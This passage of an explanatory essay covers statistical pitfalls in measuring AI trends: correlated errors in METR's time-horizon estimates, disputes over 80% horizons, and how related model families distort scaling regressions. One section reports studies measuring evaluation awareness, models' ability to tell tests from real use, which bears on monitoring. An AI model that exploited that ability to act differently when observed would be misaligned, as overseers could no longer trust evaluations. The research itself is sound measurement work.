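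The correlation is probably strongest between models of similar ability. A model's estimated horizon depends mostly on tasks near that length, so the estimates for two models with horizons of about four hours share many of the same tasks, while the estimate for a model with a horizon of four minutes depends on different ones. In the persuasion study, an error in the control group shifted the results for small and large models by the same amount, so it had little effect on the slope. An error in METR's longest tasks would affect only the recent models, which would change the slope and make several models seem to confirm the same wrong trend.

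METR doesn't have human completion times for most of the longer tasks, so it has to estimate them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

The standard remedy for correlated errors is generalized least squares, a form of regression that uses the covariances between estimates as well as their variances. The published intervals don't contain those covariances, because METR calculates each model's interval separately by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. To capture the shared errors, an analyst can resample the tasks once per round, refit every model's curve to that same set, and then refit the trend. The spread of the resulting doubling times includes errors from the choice of tasks, but not a systematic error in task lengths, which would be present in every round.

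### A joint analysis with four possible futures

A more complete solution is to estimate the tasks, the models and the trend together. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did this with a Bayesian version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In simplified form:

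log-odds of success = discrimination of task × (ability of model − difficulty of task)

difficulty = c + d × log(human time) + task effect

ability = trend(release date) + model effect

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. The task effects let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the model effects let models released on the same day differ in ability.

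This is a hierarchical statistical model, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a weight for each horizon. If an AI model succeeds at nearly every task, its ability is estimated very imprecisely, so it has less influence on the trend. The variance of the model effects acts as τ² and limits how much influence a precisely measured model can have. All the AI models share the same difficulty value for each task, which accounts for the correlation between their results.

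Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1, while METR's equal-weight regression gave about four months, so the choice of weights makes little difference to the recent trend. The choice of models matters more, because Moss's main analysis left out most of the older ones, which had a slower trend. Moss also warned that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

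The data were much less informative about the shape of the trend. Moss fitted four curves: a straight line in log horizon (exponential growth); a quadratic and a power law, which both allow growth to accelerate; and a curve that levels off. All four predicted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

| Curve | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
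|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

One forecast of when AI will automate coding uses a time horizon of 125 years as a threshold. The average forecast date for reaching that horizon is more than two and a half years earlier with the quadratic than with the straight line. Each curve's interval covers only the uncertainty that would remain if that curve were right.

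A METR researcher replied in the comments that the older data, which go back to 2019, would help rule out some of the curves, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly near a bend in the data around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding older data doesn't help much in choosing a curve if the pace of growth changed partway through.

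Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models was close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat because longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would look like a sudden acceleration as models passed through the flat region. Horizons in that region are also harder to measure, because a small error in a model's estimated ability corresponds to a large difference in task length.

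### The dispute over 80% horizons

METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Moss argued that these lengths were roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. In Moss's analysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

An 80% horizon could mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of that length. At 50% the two agree, because hard and easy tasks cancel out. At 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 points but a hard one can lower it by up to 80.

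| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newest model at the time (probably Claude Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, typical | 21 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| Moss, marginal | 0.8 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Moss had assumed that METR was calculating the typical version. METR staff replied that their method was closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, both hard and easy, so a wide spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower and β smaller. The 80% horizon is

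h × (1/4)^(1/β)

so a smaller β also makes it shorter. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at a tenth of the 50% horizon. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong description, but doubted that METR's figure was marginal either, because METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks.

The METR staff's argument is stronger, since averaging many steep curves with different midpoints gives one shallow curve, and METR fits a shallow curve directly. But this leaves the large gap between METR's 42 minutes and Moss's 5 unexplained. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian analysis that also used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks without human completion times, which included about 25 of the 30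 longest. Moss's estimate of how much difficulty varies includes the errors in those tasks' estimated lengths, which the statistician excluded by defining the horizon only for tasks that people had completed.

The two analyses therefore estimate different quantities. One is the chance of success on a task that people are known to finish in an hour, and the other also covers tasks that someone has only guessed will take an hour. The second may be more useful to an employer deciding what to delegate, because the employer also has to guess how long a task will take.

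The dispute hardly affects the trend. If all the 80% horizons are too long by the same factor, correcting them lowers the line without changing its slope. In Moss's analysis, switching from the typical to the marginal version delays the 125-year date by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

### Choices that affect the newest models most

METR published a note in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure had included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The note then examines other choices, mostly using Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time (11 hours 59 minutes).

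| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Down for most recent models |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Down about 30% for the most capable models (plausibly 0–60%) | Up about 20% (plausibly 0–50%) |
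| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Little change |

Most of these changes leave the horizons within their original confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. Removing only five tasks caused almost all of the 40% drop for Opus 4.6. These were the suite's tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, and Opus 4.6 had done especially well on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks.

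Because of the curve's shape, failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures on them greatly reduce its likelihood, and the fitting procedure chooses a shallower curve. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

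Pooling information between models reduces this problem. METR normally estimates a separate β for each model. To test other options, it left out one task family at a time and predicted the results for that family from the rest. The predictions improved as METR pulled each model's β closer to the average, and they were best when all the models had the same β. This is the limit of partial pooling, and it lowers the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The separate estimates were apparently so noisy that a shared value gave better predictions, even if the true values differ somewhat.

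Errors in the task lengths cause a different bias. About 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, so the most capable models seem to have longer horizons than they really do. METR corrects for this by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons change and extrapolating back to zero noise, which makes the result very uncertain.

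These corrections would slow the measured trend slightly because they reduce the newest horizons most. In the nine-model example above, cutting the last horizon by 40% raises the equal-weight doubling time from 5.3 to 5.6 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion after including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. Again, a change that multiplies every horizon by a similar factor has little effect on the slope. ErnestScribbler identified one untested bias that could change the slope. If METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the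 easy ones, and the estimated trend would be too slow.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Weighting can reduce the influence of an imprecise horizon estimate, but making the estimate more precise requires harder tasks.

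METR also tested models on more open-ended work that requires judgement, where they did worse than on coding. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single measure covering both kinds of task would depend on the proportion of each.

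## Moral judgement and model size: when many of the models are relatives

METR's horizon estimates share errors because every model attempts the same tasks. Estimates can also be correlated because the models are related. Developers release a model in several sizes, update it every few months and offer it with or without extended reasoning, so a study of dozens of models may cover only a few families.

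*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested whether larger models make moral choices closer to people's. It covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some are different sizes of one model, such as Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Others are successive versions of one model (DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2) or the same model with extended reasoning switched on and off.

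### Measuring closeness to human choices

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto generated 10,000 scenarios that vary nine factors, such as the characters' age, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. The effect of a factor is the average change in the probability of a choice when that factor changes, for instance from elderly to young. Each model therefore has nine effects, and its distance from people is

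D = √Σ (model's effect − human effect)²

A smaller D means closer agreement with the average participant. The participants were mostly from Western countries, so D measures agreement with them rather than the quality of a model's moral judgement.

Standard models answered all 10,000 scenarios, but reasoning models answered only the first 5,000 because they take longer. This difference hardly matters for the weights. Even if only 1,000 scenarios were informative about a given factor, its effect would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The distances are around 1, and models of the same size typically differ by about a quarter. Sampling noise is therefore a small part of the scatter, so random-effects weights would be almost equal.

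### The size effect with and without families

Takemoto gave every configuration equal weight and found a Spearman rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. Size explained half of the variance in log distance. The fitted curve was D ∝ S^(−0.10), where D is the distance and S is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size corresponds to a distance about 21% smaller.

Takemoto next used a mixed-effects regression, a kind of hierarchical model. He sorted the configurations into five groups (DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other") and let each have its own intercept and slope for size. He then added release date, reasoning ability and an interaction between size and reasoning.

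| Analysis | Slope of log distance on log size | Standard error | Reduction in distance per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | −0.10 | 0.01 | 21% |
| Family intercepts and slopes | −0.096 | 0.014 | 20% |
| Also release date | −0.096 | 0.014 | 20% |
| Also reasoning | −0.101 | 0.012 | 21% |
| Also size × reasoning: standard models | −0.120 | 0.016 | 24% |
| Also size × reasoning: reasoning models | −0.063 | not reported | 14% |

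Accounting for families leaves the size effect almost unchanged. The slope of −0.120 in the final analysis applies only to standard models, so it doesn't show that the overall effect is stronger. Adding the interaction of 0.057 gives a weaker slope of −0.063 for reasoning models. Reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, but by only 9% at 100 billion.

Release date did not improve the fit (p = 0.76). This is weak evidence against progress over time, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

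In the final analysis, the size slope has about six degrees of freedom, despite the 75 configurations, because it can vary between only five groups. The slope is still clearly negative, with a 95% interval from about −0.16 to −0.08. Takemoto also found a negative slope within each group.

Five groups are too few to estimate the differences between families well. In the final fit, the correlation between family intercepts and slopes is exactly −1.00, which usually means the data are not sufficient to estimate the two separately. The "Other" group puts GPT, Claude and Mistral models in one family, although different companies made them.

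### How ten relatives can count as 1.2 models

Suppose that model-level estimates have a variance of σ² around the overall average or trend, and that two models from one family have a correlation of ρ. The sum of m estimates from that family then has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives

variance of the family mean = σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

With ten models and ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.82σ². As with the related test environments, the effective number is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which here is only 1.2 independent models. Adding more related models would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25.

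Equal weighting ignores the relationships between models. If a study has ten models from one family and one from each of nine others, the large family gets 53% of the weight, and the average of all 19 models is only as precise as an average of four unrelated ones. Using one model from each family would make it as precise as an average of ten. The nine extra siblings make the equally weighted average less precise because they shift weight towards a single developer. The most precise weighting would give the whole family about 12%.

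A ρ of 0.8 is realistic for some measurements. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) reports scores for 23 models from seven families. Fitting a separate baseline for each family and a shared slope for size to these scores gives a ρ of about 0.8 for linguistic competence (grammar, vocabulary and sentence meaning), but only about 0.3 for memorised facts. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven families, but they suggest that dependence varies with the behaviour measured, even for the same models.

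In Takemoto's data, the family and residual variances from the first mixed-effects fit imply a ρ of about 0.16 for models with 1 billion parameters. If that held at every size and each group had 15 members, the 75 configurations would carry as much information about an average as 23 independent ones. However, the calculation treats all members of a family as equally related, and two versions of DeepSeek V3 are probably more alike than two Qwen models of different sizes and generations.

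As with METR's horizons, correlation makes comparisons more precise. When ρ is 0.8, the difference between two siblings has one fifth of the variance of the difference between two unrelated models. Ten sizes of one family can therefore give a precise estimate of how results change with size in that family, but they provide little evidence about other families.

### Within-family and between-family trends

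The within-family trend compares larger and smaller models in the same family, while the between-family trend shows whether developers with larger models tend to have higher or lower results. The two trends have opposite signs in this invented example, where size is in logarithmic units and the rate is how often a model shows some unwanted behaviour.

| Family | Sizes | Rates | Average size | Average rate |
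|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30%, 25%, 20% | 2 | 25% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 40%, 35%, 30% | 4 | 35% |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 50%, 45%, 40% | 6 | 45% |

The rate falls by 5 points per unit of size within every family but rises by 5 points per unit across the family averages. An equal-weight line through all nine models has a slope of +3, which matches neither trend.

The pooled slope is an average of the two trends, weighted by how much of the variation in size each one covers:

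pooled slope = share within × within-family slope + share between × between-family slope

Here 20% of the variation in size is within families and 80% is between them, so the pooled slope is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 5 = +3. This is related to Simpson's paradox. If each developer had released a wider range of sizes around the same average, the within-family share would grow and the pooled slope could become negative, even though the trends within and between families stayed the same.

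A researcher who wants to predict the next, larger model in family A needs the within-family trend, while someone choosing between developers needs to compare the families. Neither the trend nor the comparison fully isolates the effect of size, since even within a family, a larger model may also have more training data or a later release date.

### What family intercepts remove

A family intercept gives each family its own baseline. If the intercepts are free to take any value, fitting them is the same as subtracting each family's average model size and average result from its members' values. This removes everything the members share, including the developer's usual training data and methods, and leaves only the within-family slope, which is −5 in the example.

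When each family has its own intercept, a family with only one model contributes nothing to the slope. Subtracting the family's average leaves zero for both size and result, and the intercept can fit any rate perfectly. Adding a fourth family with a single model of size 7 and a rate of 80% would raise the pooled slope from +3 to +5.6, but the within-family slope would stay at −5. A family with several models of the same size also contributes nothing to the within-family slope.

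Takemoto's mixed-effects regression uses random intercepts, which it assumes come from a normal distribution unrelated to size. These remove only part of the difference between families. In the simplest version, without family slopes, the regression subtracts this fraction of each family's average:

fraction = 1 − √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

For ρ = 0.16 and 15 members, the fraction is about one half. The fitted slope is therefore a mixture of the within-family and between-family trends, and a single-member family can still affect it. Separating the trends requires two terms for size, one for the family's average and another for each model's distance from that average:

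result = a + b_within × (size − family average size) + b_between × family average size + family effect + error

The between-family slope would depend on five points, one per group. The within-family slope is easier to estimate, and Takemoto's separate lines for each group suggest that it is negative too.

In the data from Collado-Montañez and colleagues, the estimated effect of size changes little when models are compared only within their families. A tenfold increase in size raises linguistic competence by 6.7 points in the pooled regression and 5.7 points within families. For memorised facts, the increases are 13.6 and 14.2 points. Size alone explains about half of the variance in linguistic competence, while size and family together explain about 93%. Families can therefore differ greatly without distorting the slope, provided that the better families are not consistently larger or smaller.

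### Trends in real families

A less reassuring example comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reported that the signal of this ability grew with model size according to a power law across 15 models from four families. The researchers measured it with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. But one family had only one model and two others had two each, so the data contained few comparisons within families. The researchers also left Qwen models out of the main analysis because their results looked anomalous and did not rise with size.

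*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and looked at more sizes per family. Its measure was AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of test and real contexts.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Best AUROC at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
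| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 |

A shared within-family slope fitted to these results is −0.05 per tenfold increase in size. Qwen supplies about three quarters of the information, because it has the most models and the widest range of sizes, and its trend is nearly flat. The fall in Gemma is more than four times its standard error for 400 test items, but it involves only three models. The earlier study's measurements could still be correct, since Manek used different generations of Gemma and Llama, but a rising trend across families is a poor guide to the trend within the next family.

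Slopes can also differ a lot between families without changing sign. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages. On questions whose answers do not depend on the region, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy from 37.5% to 56.7% for Llama 3.1, but only from 39.7% to 41.4% for Apertus. Romanou and colleagues therefore gave each family its own intercept and slope, which also avoids overly narrow intervals. The average slope was 0.43 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.73. This interval is wide for a benchmark of 220,000 questions, partly because only six families provide slopes. The researchers omitted a seventh, Tiny Aya, because all four of its models have 3.35 billion parameters.

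Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined size trends within model families instead of fitting a pooled slope. They asked models to rate their own states, such as how happy they were, and compared the ratings with probes of the models' activations. The link between the rating and the probe reading taken after the question grew stronger with model size in Llama but not in Gemma. The study's only Qwen model could not contribute to either trend. The Llama trend used three models and the Gemma trend four, so the difference may not hold for larger models.

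In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that standard methods for extracting a general capability score from many benchmarks tend to produce a proxy for model size. A behaviour that appears to grow with capability may therefore only be growing with size. Comparing models within a family does little to separate the two, because both usually increase together. Comparing models of the same size from different families is more useful. In the tests by Collado-Montañez and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69% on linguistic competence and Llama-3.2-3B scored 58%. Family intercepts remove such differences between families, so they suit a question about size better than one about capability.

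Whether larger models show better moral judgement may depend on how it is measured. *MoReBench* scores how models reason about moral problems, whereas Takemoto measured only their choices. Scale AI reports that the largest models in a family did not consistently outscore the mid-sized ones on *MoReBench*.

### Is "family" the right grouping?

A family name is a weak basis for statistical assumptions about which models are related. Models with different names may be closely related, because many developers train on similar text and because developers can distil a model, which means training it on the outputs of another model, possibly from a different company. Two generations with the same name may also have little in common.

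There is evidence that models from different families also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on estimation problems were strongly correlated, but not detectably more within families than between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more similar errors among models with the same developer or base architecture, but also among accurate models generally.

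These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes on the same questions, whereas the ρ in the formula above measures whether siblings' overall results depart from the trend in the same direction. A hard question that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the slope, just as the shared control groups in the persuasion study didn't. The findings therefore give reason to doubt that families are independent, but they don't provide a value of ρ for a regression on size.

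One reply is that a family only has to be a useful approximation. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe a family as a "working grouping" of models with similar training and design. They count a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict, which gives them 170 families for 285 models. In their theory, estimates become precise as the number of families grows, not the number of models per family. So if the base and fine-tuned versions are strongly related, 170 overstates the independent evidence.

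Analysts can check how much this matters by regrouping the models. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates between copies of the same model, averaged its results within seven families before correlating two measures. The rank correlation was 0.89. It was 0.94 without Qwen, 0.88 with Qwen split into three generations, and at least 0.83 with any single family left out. The direction of the result therefore didn't depend on how the Qwen models were grouped. Adjusting for the models' initial accuracy reduced the correlation to 0.77, with a p-value of 0.09, because seven families are too few to adjust with much precision.

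A more ambitious option is to replace family labels with measured similarity. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that family intercepts ignore the structure inside a family, while phylogenetic methods can use the whole tree, including how long ago two branches separated. For AI models, *PhyloLM* (Yax et al., 2024) infers a tree from the text that models produce, and it recovered the known relationships among five Mistral models. A regression could use the distances between models to assume a higher correlation for closer relatives, without sharp family boundaries.

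But the distances depend on the prompts and the models' responses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied PhyloLM to 30 models and found that another measure of similarity still helped predict which models fail together. A distance based on mathematics prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how closely two models' moral choices are related.
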